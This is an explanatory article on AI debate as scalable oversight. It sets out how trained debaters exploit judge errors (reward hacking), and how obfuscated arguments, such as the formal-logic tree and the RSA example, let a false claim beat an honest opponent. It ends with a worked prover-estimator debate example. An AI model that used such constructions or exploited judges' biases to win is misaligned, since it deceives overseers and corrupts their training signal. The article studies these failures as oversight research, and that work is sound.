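# What judge exploitation does and does not show about obfuscated arguments

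## Debate, learned judges and the inference in question

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two models argue over a question in front of a judge, whose verdict determines each model's training reward. The judge may be a person or another model, and is usually weaker than the debaters. Proponents hope that a capable opponent will expose false arguments, so that true ones win more often and training favours them.

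A false argument may win a debate because the judge makes a mistake, or because the opponent, though as able as the debater who made it, cannot find the flaw. Researchers call the second kind of argument obfuscated. Training experiments have documented the exploitation of judges' mistakes in some detail, but those results are not necessarily evidence about obfuscated arguments.

### The proposal of 2018

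Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its simplest version, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each model trains to raise its probability of winning. Both debaters can be copies of a single network that learns by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer.

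Their example is choosing a holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither has listed every relevant consideration, such as the beaches or Alaska's summer weather. Each reply addresses the point the previous one depended on, so the exchange follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

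When a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, an opponent should be able to win by pointing out one false step and ignoring the rest. The debate narrows to the disputed step, then to a part of that step, until it reaches a leaf claim, which is small enough for the judge to check directly. Irving and colleagues note that competitive debating between people works differently, because it penalises a side that leaves any argument unanswered. They also see a complication with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. Debaters would have to state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent could attack a weak piece only for overconfidence.

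Counting prime numbers illustrates this narrowing. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the primes below a trillion. The judge asks her for the count in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. The two must add up to her total, so at least one is false. Bob names a false half, Alice splits that half again, and after about forty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number for primality.

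Every round of that procedure relies on Bob knowing which half is false. In the paper's theory he always knows, because the debaters have unlimited computing power. On that assumption, and with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A judge who checks one model's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, those whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. The paper presents this as an analogy, with no expectation that real models will reach the limit.

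For real debaters, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper leaves this claim to be tested by experiment, and adds that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger one may be able to lie in ways that its opponent cannot refute.

### Learned judges

Training takes more debates than people have time to read. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting this learned judge decide most debates. They expected that it could be less capable than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

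*AI safety via debate* reports a small experiment with a learned judge, though one that had never seen a human verdict. The judge was an image classifier trying to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Liars could pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, particularly easily. The paper attributes this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which meant an honest debater could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

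More recent experiments use a general-purpose language model as the judge and train the debaters by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from another model's verdicts, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, built at Google DeepMind. A proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker language model, the judge, then votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the fraction *r* of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, apart from penalties for bad formatting or excess length.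 If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, for example, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stays the same throughout training. The debaters' rewards do not depend on the correct answers to the problems, which the experimenters use only to measure how often the proposer and the judge are right.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give two reasons for using a model as the judge. The first is that most tasks have some part that no program can score, such as whether code is easy to maintain. The second is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), which is too much for humans to review quickly. They acknowledge that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

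### Reward hacking and judge exploitation

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting faults in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. Judge exploitation is reward hacking in which the fault is an error or bias of the judge. The usual symptom is that reward rises while accuracy falls. Kenton and colleagues measure reward hacking as a decline during training in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

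An invented example with a single model and no opponent shows how this happens without any intention to deceive. The judge accepts 80% of the model's correct answers, 30% of its wrong answers written in a plain style and 90% of its wrong answers written in a confident style. At the start, 70% of the model's answers are correct, 25% are wrong and in the plain style, and 5% are wrong and in the confident style. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.68.

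Now let training multiply the share of each kind of answer by e^(*k* × acceptance rate) and rescale the shares so that they add up to one. The number *k* stands for how hard training pushes towards reward. (This is the exact solution when training trades reward against distance from the starting model, in the standard measure of that distance.)

| Training pressure *k* | Correct | Plain, wrong | Confident, wrong | Average reward |
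|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 87% | 3% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 84% | under 1% | 16% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 41% | under 1% | 59% | 0.86 |
| 60 | 3% | under 1% | 97% | 0.90 |

At first, training mostly removes the plain wrong answers, and accuracy rises along with reward. Once those are gone, the only difference left is between 80% and 90%, and it favours the wrong answers. The judge never changes, but the share of its verdicts that are right drops from 74% to 12% because training has moved the model towards answers the judge gets wrong. Testing the judge on the starting model's answers would not have revealed the problem. In the real runs without an opponent, accuracy also rose, peaked and then fell while reward kept climbing.

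Debate is meant to lower the 90% rate at which the judge accepts confident wrong answers. If an opponent points out the error and the judge accepts the objection, that rate might fall to 40%. A critic who attacks every answer could also lower acceptance of correct answers from 80% to 60%. Training would still move towards the truth, because its direction depends on which kind of answer wins more often.

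An opponent can draw a judge's attention to something it overlooked, but this doesn't help if the judge still misjudges what it is shown. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* illustrates the difference with a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which a player gives a clue that should lead a partner to the good words on a list and away from the bad ones. A simulated judge estimates how well each clue will do. The "negligent" judge skips two of the four bad words, while the "biased" judge looks at all four but halves the similarity between the clue and two of them. Both therefore overrate bad clues. A critic who can point to a skipped word fully corrects the negligent judge but does not help the biased one, which misjudges the word even after the critic has pointed to it. The code guarantees both outcomes, so they are not a discovery about real judges.

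### From exploited judges to obfuscated arguments

The debate proposal concedes that training models to be convincing sounds like training them to deceive, but responds that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces agents that fool their reward functions. It also asks whether a debater could make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, without the other debater pointing it out.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported something close to this in debates between people over physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew to be flawed, though neither could find the flaw. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, the opponent can do no better than guess at random which subclaim is false.

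Set beside the record of exploited judges, this suggests an inference:

1. Models trained against judges find ways to win without being right.
2. Obfuscated arguments are a way to win without being right.
3. So trained debaters will find obfuscated arguments.

The first premise is closest to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's hypothesis that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They suggest that debate might prevent it, and do not extend the hypothesis to obfuscated arguments. The second premise follows from what Barnes and Christiano observed. They also suspected that there may be fairly general dishonest strategies of this kind, and Barnes added in a comment that models might be capable of a strategy that people are not naturally very good at.

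The conclusion is much less secure than either premise. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in the human debates of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which were about reading comprehension rather than physics. Barnes has also since become less sure of her recipe for constructing such arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which presents a form of debate designed to withstand obfuscation, she called it "definitely plausible" that the recipe does not work for arbitrary propositions.

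In the same discussion, a reader asked what happens if human judges have a systematic bias, such as rating every cheerful claim as probable. Irving replied by imagining a judge who examines every branch of the argument, with no debaters choosing which branches to examine. Bias can spoil the result even then, so the problem does not depend on what debate training produces. Obfuscated arguments are different because a reliable judge who examined every branch would find the flaw.

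A win over a faulty judge shows that the judge erred, but not that the winning argument was obfuscated. An argument is obfuscated only if an equally able opponent could not have found its flaw. Training that reliably finds judges' errors therefore does not show whether obfuscated arguments exist for the questions under debate, or whether training would find them if they do.

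## How an obfuscated argument defeats an honest opponent

Bob can win the debate about the primes below a trillion because he always knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Suppose instead that both debaters know the true total for the whole range, but otherwise can count exactly only over short intervals and must estimate over longer ones. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She estimates the count in each half, then adjusts both estimates equally until they add up to her total. Bob knows at least one half is wrong, but his estimates are no better than hers, so he can only guess which to challenge. He faces the same guess at every later split. If the range holds 1,024 intervals short enough to count, roughly eight of them will contain an error, and Bob's guesses will lead him to one of those less than 1% of the time.

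*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, described a general form of this example as a case of the "long computation problem". Barnes and Christiano later wrote about the same difficulty as "obfuscated arguments", after encountering it repeatedly in debates between people.

### The physics debates

Barnes and colleagues took short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The experimenters wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

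Free-text debates did not work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or repeated the most persuasive part of their case. The team changed the rules to address one problem at a time. In the structured version, each debater supports an answer with a few subclaims and objects to the other's. One disputed subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and the verdict depends only on the last round. To choose the next topic, a debater gives up a small part of its score, which an honest debater can win back by reaching the flaw.

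Dishonest debaters then turned to ambiguity. In one debate, the dishonest debater counted the air trapped inside "the iceberg" as part of it only when that helped their argument. The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. That copy cannot know which reading will be convenient later. Nobody can copy a person, so the rules for human debaters approximated this by going back and replaying a round, or by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

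Barnes and Christiano found that workers from the recruitment service Positly often judged inattentively or reasoned poorly, so they screened for people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the physics problems themselves. The team also sought better debaters. Its call for recruits, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, invited people to try to break the rules and offered $30 an hour to those who would train as honest debaters.

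Once the simpler tricks were under better control, the remaining difficulty was an argument that the honest debater could not fault. In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she had the same knowledge and skill and was fairly sure that this was wrong, but she could not point to the mistake.

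She could have fallen back on the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler. But a judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano then built arguments of this kind deliberately. They published trees for three questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node of a tree is a subquestion with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every node, and at the early branches they could not tell which half of the tree contained it. They thought they could build a tree like this for every physics question they had been studying.

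Honest arguments also produced large trees. One had around 30 nodes, and less than half of it had been expanded. Another, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf claim in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node of that tree, because its author had not thought hard enough about which supporting quotations would be available.

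Even in an honest tree, the judge could have to make very fine distinctions at the leaves. Debaters gave probabilities for their claims, and in the 30-node tree their largest disagreement over a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. The rules scored the probabilities for accuracy, because otherwise a debater who said 99.99% when the right figure was 98% would win 98% of the time. Suppose the honest debater gives a true leaf claim 99.9% and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalises confident errors, the judge has to be about 98.9% sure of the claim before the honest debater has the higher expected score. Barnes and Christiano reported that judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater at a leaf, and thought this was probably too demanding.

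All this is evidence, though fairly informal, that such arguments exist in physics. The team published examples but no rate at which obfuscated arguments beat honest opponents. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can do this. They had come up with a number of arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could become good at making them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts. The tactic's value was even less clear in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater had many other ways to cause confusion.

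### What makes an argument obfuscated

By Barnes and Christiano's definition, both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false. The argument also has to meet these conditions:

1. Only a few of its steps are flawed, though they are enough to make it invalid.
2. It is so large that nobody is likely to find a flaw by searching through it.
3. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
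4. The honest debater has no way to convince the judge that a flaw would have been found if it existed.

The need for the fourth condition is clearest from the honest debater's own argument, which may be just as long. A dishonest opponent can claim that this argument, too, contains a mistake that neither debater can locate. If the honest debater could persuade the judge that any mistake in it would have been found, the opponent's failure to produce one would count in the argument's favour, and the judge could tell the two arguments apart.

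Several things can prevent this. Perhaps a mistake would not have come to light, or the honest debater may not know whether it would have. The debater may also know this only from experience that is hard to convey. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, which she did not know, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A lay judge has the same problem in every field, and cannot do much with an expert's report that an approach feels messy.

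The judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about whether the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it. The steps the judge checks are all correct if the argument is honest, and almost all correct if it is obfuscated.

### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano give a construction in formal logic that shows how a single error can end up anywhere in a large tree. Alice wants to defend a false claim X. She picks another proposition, B, that she and Bob both consider about 50% likely to be true, and makes two subclaims:

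- B implies X.
- (B implies X) implies X.

Together these entail X, so Bob cannot object to the argument's structure. In formal logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, which gives the following possibilities.

| X | B | B implies X | (B implies X) implies X |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |
| True | Either | True | True |

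If X is false, exactly one of the two subclaims is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Bob doesn't know whether B is true, so he doesn't know which subclaim to attack.

Alice can now defend each subclaim in the same way, with a new proposition in the role of B. Each true subclaim splits into two true ones, and the false subclaim splits into one true and one false. After *d* levels there are 2^*d* leaves, and exactly one of them is false.

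At depth 10 that means one false leaf among 1,024. A judge who checks 20 leaves at random has about a 2% chance of finding it. At depth 20 there are more than a million leaves, and the chance falls to about 0.002%. Bob is certain that the argument as a whole is wrong, but at depth 10 he can honestly say only that any given leaf is 99.9% likely to be true.

The construction takes Alice little work. A debate follows one path down the tree, so she needs only ten unsettled propositions, not one for every node. But it depends on Bob knowing nothing useful about any of them. If he can pick the false side 90% of the time at each level, he reaches the false leaf in about 35% of debates. If he is right 70% of the time, that falls to about 3%, and if he guesses, to 0.1%. Even a moderately good sense of where an argument goes wrong therefore makes an honest opponent much more likely to reach the false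 leaf.

A real debate also needs to end in claims that a judge can settle at a glance, and formal logic doesn't provide them. "B implies X" is no easier to check than X, and the formulas grow longer at every level. Barnes and Christiano's method for ordinary arguments uses subclaims with more content. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if assumed true. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

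After many repetitions, the debater has either arrived at a true claim, which it can defend honestly, or accumulated a large stock of false but relevant claims that it is allowed to assume, which makes the next false claim easy to support. How reliably anyone can find suitable subclaims outside logic is an empirical question, and the physics trees are the main evidence the pair offered.

### The RSA-2048 example

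RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors (other than itself). Bob says that it does. He applies a test that can recognise a composite number without finding its factors, and he gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says that it has none. She picks a number X such that a factor seems about as likely to lie below X as above it, and argues:

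1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.

Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could reliably tell which at every split, about a thousand such answers would identify the smaller factor, and he would have solved a problem thought to be intractable. Alice can say that Bob's proof contains an error somewhere and that she doesn't know where either.

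*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, gives a version in which Alice divides the range into many intervals and claims that none contains a factor. At most two of those claims are false, and Bob has to check every interval to find them. This removes the efficiency that debate was supposed to bring. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 smaller steps that a person can check. The debaters need to write out only about 2,000 steps in all if Bob knows which large step is wrong, but they may have to write out a million if he doesn't.

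Barnes and Christiano offer the RSA example only as a simple illustration and do not believe it would be a problem for debate. The two arguments look very different, and Bob might well convince the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be much easier than factoring the number. Alice's failure to find one would then count against her. Barnes told Filan that the proof would not be very long. The example therefore does not meet the condition that the honest debater be unable to show that a flaw would have been found. Barnes and Christiano think that the arguments can be harder to tell apart in practical cases, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

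The 2024 post suggests that in this case Bob could also multiply two primes of his own and show the product to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. If the copy claims that some interval contains no factor when it does contain one, Bob can produce the factor and expose the lie. The new number has to look just like the original, or the copy may notice the trap and admit that it doesn't know.

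For other problems, such as some based on cryptographic hash functions, it is not feasible to generate a question together with its hidden answer. A reader of the post also asked why the copy would not always say "I don't know." The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if the two problems were known to be about equally hard, and that the researchers did not know how to make that assumption precise in a useful way.

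### Why a judge cannot reject every long argument

A judge could refuse to accept any long argument in which every step has to hold. That would improve soundness, the property that dishonest arguments do not win, but damage completeness, the property that honest arguments can win. Mathematical proofs often have this form, and the honest physics arguments were also long and fairly conjunctive, so an error in any one of many steps could undermine them. Checking a few steps does little to separate honest arguments from dishonest ones. An honest argument with 1,024 leaves always passes twenty random checks, but an argument of the same size with one false leaf also passes 98% of the time.

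Honest debaters cannot always shorten their arguments. An expert's real reasons often rest on concepts that a lay judge lacks, or on a feel for the subject, and replacing these with steps the judge can follow takes a lot of space. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident on many more questions than they could answer, in a reasonable time, with a written argument whose every step a layperson can inspect.

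Models may have the same problem. Barnes described to Filan a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to state how well the rule did on each half of the training data, then split each half again. An efficient model will not have stored these figures, so if one is wrong, neither debater can identify it.

A less drastic policy is to reject arguments that a few errors could overturn. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, apply this policy to a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them support it. If the overall claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which subclaims are false, and have about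 a one in four chance of catching a false one.

If Alice claims that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper would reverse the result, and Bob may have to check all 50. Under the rule Li and colleagues propose, he can instead defeat her by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

They measure this sensitivity, written ρ, by giving each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors big enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this condition. In the 66-paper case, each cited paper can have a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 4. When *n* subclaims must all be true, each needs a weight of 1, so the total is *n*. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to these weights, he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, and he reaches a false leaf after *d*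 levels with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, one debate catches Alice at least one time in 64, so a few hundred repetitions are nearly certain to catch her. The full tree would have 99³ leaves, close to a million. The formal-logic construction has a sensitivity of only 2 at each step, but over ten levels that gives Bob one chance in 1,024 of catching her. That tree has 1,024 leaves, so repeating the debate is no less work for him than checking them all.

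Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than about ρ^*d* checks when human judgement is the only way to learn whether a leaf is true and each leaf is a different question. This holds even if the judge sees the whole tree and has an honest debater to help. The result applies to an opponent with no independent idea of where the flaw lies, but not to one who can recognise a suspicious branch, and they leave open whether a protocol could use that kind of knowledge.

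Their rule seems reasonable for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, and it covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. But an honest argument that is too sensitive still loses under it. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no supporting argument small enough or robust enough to verify by sampling.

They also express the loss in terms of complexity classes. For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class in which a solution may be exponentially long. If the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which are roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly using random choices. A commenter on *Debate update* suggested having each debater write out a complete argument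 in advance for the other to quote from. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

### Flaws that nobody planted

An obfuscated argument can arise without any intent to hide something. A programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one huge, untested function has almost certainly included some bugs. The programmer and the reviewer may both be sure of this, even if neither can say where the bugs are. If the programmer keeps defending the code, the reviewer is in the position of the honest debater, even though the programmer hid nothing and nearly every line is fine.

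Barnes did not design the mistake in her Bernoulli argument either. She applied a familiar principle, got an answer she believed to be wrong, and could not find the reason. The recipe she and Christiano give starts from an answer that "may or may not be true", so a debater can follow it without knowing whether the argument will contain a flaw. The debater only has to keep finding plausible support for that answer.

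Reading a debater's private reasoning would therefore not be enough to refute the argument. It might reveal that the debater doubts its own conclusion or knows it is false, but it could not reveal which step is wrong if the debater has never worked that out.

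## Two tests that separate judge exploitation from obfuscation

A false argument that exploits the judge and one that is obfuscated lead to the same verdict, so an observer cannot tell from the verdict alone which kind won. Two changes to the debate would distinguish them, but these are thought experiments that follow from the definitions, not established procedures.

1. **Corrected judge.** Make the judge right about every leaf claim it has to assess, and change nothing else.
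2. **Informed opponent.** Tell the honest opponent where the flaw is, and change nothing else.

After each change, the question is whether the false argument still wins.

When Alice gives a false count of the primes, the judge can already count correctly over any short interval. Correcting the judge therefore makes no difference, and Bob still reaches an interval with a false count less than 1% of the time. If someone tells Bob at every split which half is wrong, he reaches one every time and the judge sees the error.

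The biased judge in the Codenames simulation gives the opposite result. Telling the critic which words the judge misjudges doesn't help, because the critic already has that information. Correcting the judge's estimates ends the exploit.

Either change is enough to prevent exploitation of the negligent Codenames judge, which skips some of the bad words. A corrected judge would notice the skipped words, and an informed critic would point them out. Any competent critic would find them without help, so exploiting this kind of error works only when the judge has no competent critic.

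| Why the false argument wins | With a corrected judge | With an informed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| It is obfuscated | Still wins | Loses |
| The judge has a stubborn bias | Loses | Still wins |
| The judge overlooks an error that a competent opponent would find | Loses | Loses |
| It is obfuscated, and the judge would also misjudge the flawed step | Still wins | Still wins |

In the last case, only the two changes together would defeat the argument.

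An experiment without an opponent cannot show that an argument is obfuscated, because that depends on what an equally able opponent can find. When a single model learns to convince a judge, the experiment can show that the judge accepts false answers. Some of those answers may contain flaws that no equally able opponent could find, but testing this would require another experiment with such an opponent.

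A weak critic can also produce a result that looks just like obfuscation. If the critic misses an ordinary error and the debate never reaches the false step, correcting the judge will not help, but informing the critic will. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised a related case, in which the debater making the argument knows where the flaw is and the opponent does not. Irving replied that their work assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same model or similar ones. He expected a much stronger debater to be able to make arguments its opponent could not answer.

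### What the tests take for granted

The corrected judge must still assess only as many leaf claims as before. A judge that could correctly check all 1,024 leaves of an argument would avoid its own errors and also defeat an obfuscated argument, so its success would not distinguish the two problems. Barnes and Christiano note that an elaborate debate is unnecessary when there are enough resources to check every leaf.

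The judge also needs a rule for debates that end without exposing a flaw. A typical obfuscated debate ends at a true leaf claim, and judging that claim correctly does not settle whether the rest of the argument is sound. The table uses the rule that Alice wins unless Bob exposes a false step. Under the opposite rule she would lose these debates, but so would an honest debater with an equally long argument. An observer would then have to look for honest arguments that lose as well as false ones that win.

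### Wrong answers and intractable searches

Complexity theory gives a more exact way to state the difference. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. A program can consult the oracle while carrying out instructions written in ordinary language.

The post's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding whether a study has such flaws takes human judgement, so the program queries the oracle about each study. A language model could carry out the review by predicting the oracle's answers, but someone would then have to check all the predictions.

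Debate reduces how much the judge has to check when the whole computation is short enough to write down. Alice writes out every step, including her predictions of the oracle's answers. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step with at most one question to the oracle. This protocol is called doubly-efficient debate. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the computation, and the honest debater does little more work than the computation requires.

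Obfuscation arises when the computation is too long to write out in steps a person can judge. The post represents the debaters' own heuristics with another oracle, which may answer "I don't know". If this oracle gives that answer for every step of Alice's argument, she can fill in the answers herself and get exactly one wrong, without either debater knowing which. Bob then loses even if the human oracle makes no mistakes, because finding the right question to ask it is intractable.

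Judge exploitation relies on wrong answers from the human oracle. Correcting the judge fixes those answers, while informing the opponent gives it the result of the search. The model has no separate standard of truth for such judgements. It defines the correct answer to the original question as whatever the program would return after consulting the oracle, so a theorem that debate finds this answer does not show whether the oracle is right.

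### Two assumptions in a safety case

The same division appears in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest. Part of the safety case is a claim that the debate game rewards correct answers.

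The safety case supports that claim with a hypothetical process, M, that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every leaf of the resulting tree. Running M would take far too much computation. The safety case has to show that trained debaters give almost the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

Obfuscated arguments can make the debaters' answers differ from M's, because a debate that follows one path may miss a flaw that expanding the whole debate would expose. Systematic human error can make M's own answers false, because M would consult the same biased judge at every leaf. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so they concentrate on systematic ones. They need a limit on how far human judgement departs from reality, and another on how far the simulated judge departs from human judgement.

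They suggest testing people in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. Those results might not carry over to subjects where nobody knows the answers. They expect that getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight.

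Buhl and colleagues also describe a failure that fits neither category. A debater might use a term in one sense in one subclaim and another elsewhere. Each leaf claim could then be true even though the argument is invalid. If the judge sees only leaf claims, correcting the judge would not help, and an opponent who knew about the switch might have no way to show it. An argument that survives both tests is therefore not necessarily obfuscated, since the rules may prevent the opponent from using what it knows. Cross-examination can deal with shifting definitions, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does not include it.

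### A protocol for systematic human error

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Irving considers how debate might tolerate a biased judge. He assumes the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

Irving's protocol lets Bob overrule the judge on some questions. He chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions, and he can replace the judge's answer to any marked question with his own. If ε is 1%, Alice has to win even after Bob has overturned whichever 1% of answers hurts her most. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can do this only if her claim has an argument that withstands that many errors.

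The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. A judge might be wrong about 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. If half of the leaf claims came from that 1%, the judge could be wrong about half of them. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume the judge's error rate on them.

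A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. It also suggested raising ε until debate stops making progress on the tasks researchers care about, then lowering it a little. The reply said this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by usefulness rather than safety. The reader also worried that the answers relevant to any one question might be such a small share of the answers to all questions that Bob could overturn every relevant one.

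The result does not cover obfuscated arguments because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any flaw. Irving was unsure what would happen with more limited debaters. By contrast, prover-estimator debate limits the debaters' computing power, but its theory assumes that the judge's answers about leaf claims are correct.

### Prover-estimator debate step by step

In most recursive debates, Bob has to choose which subclaim to attack. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

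1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol compares these with Bob's earlier probability for the claim they support. If they disagree in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward proportional to the gap. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses the same amount.
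5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. When they reach a leaf claim, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether the claim is true. Her final reward depends on how far Bob was from the judge's answer and whether she called the direction correctly. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the leaf claim, which stops her from tailoring it to the debate.

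Alice also receives a small starting reward that increases with the probability Bob assigns to her answer. Bob's total reward is the negative of hers. The stakes increase by a factor of ρ at each level, where ρ is the maximum sensitivity to small errors that an argument may have.

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, all of which must be true, and each is small enough for the judge to check. Here ρ is 10. The starting reward is worth up to 0.01, the comparison in step 4 up to 0.1, and the judge's ruling up to 1.

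First, let Alice defend a false claim with an obfuscated argument. Exactly one of its ten subclaims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and says that each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the comparison. She then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and earns 0.1, but the other time she loses 0.9, so on average she earns nothing. If she had honestly said that the main claim was false, she would have earned 0.01.

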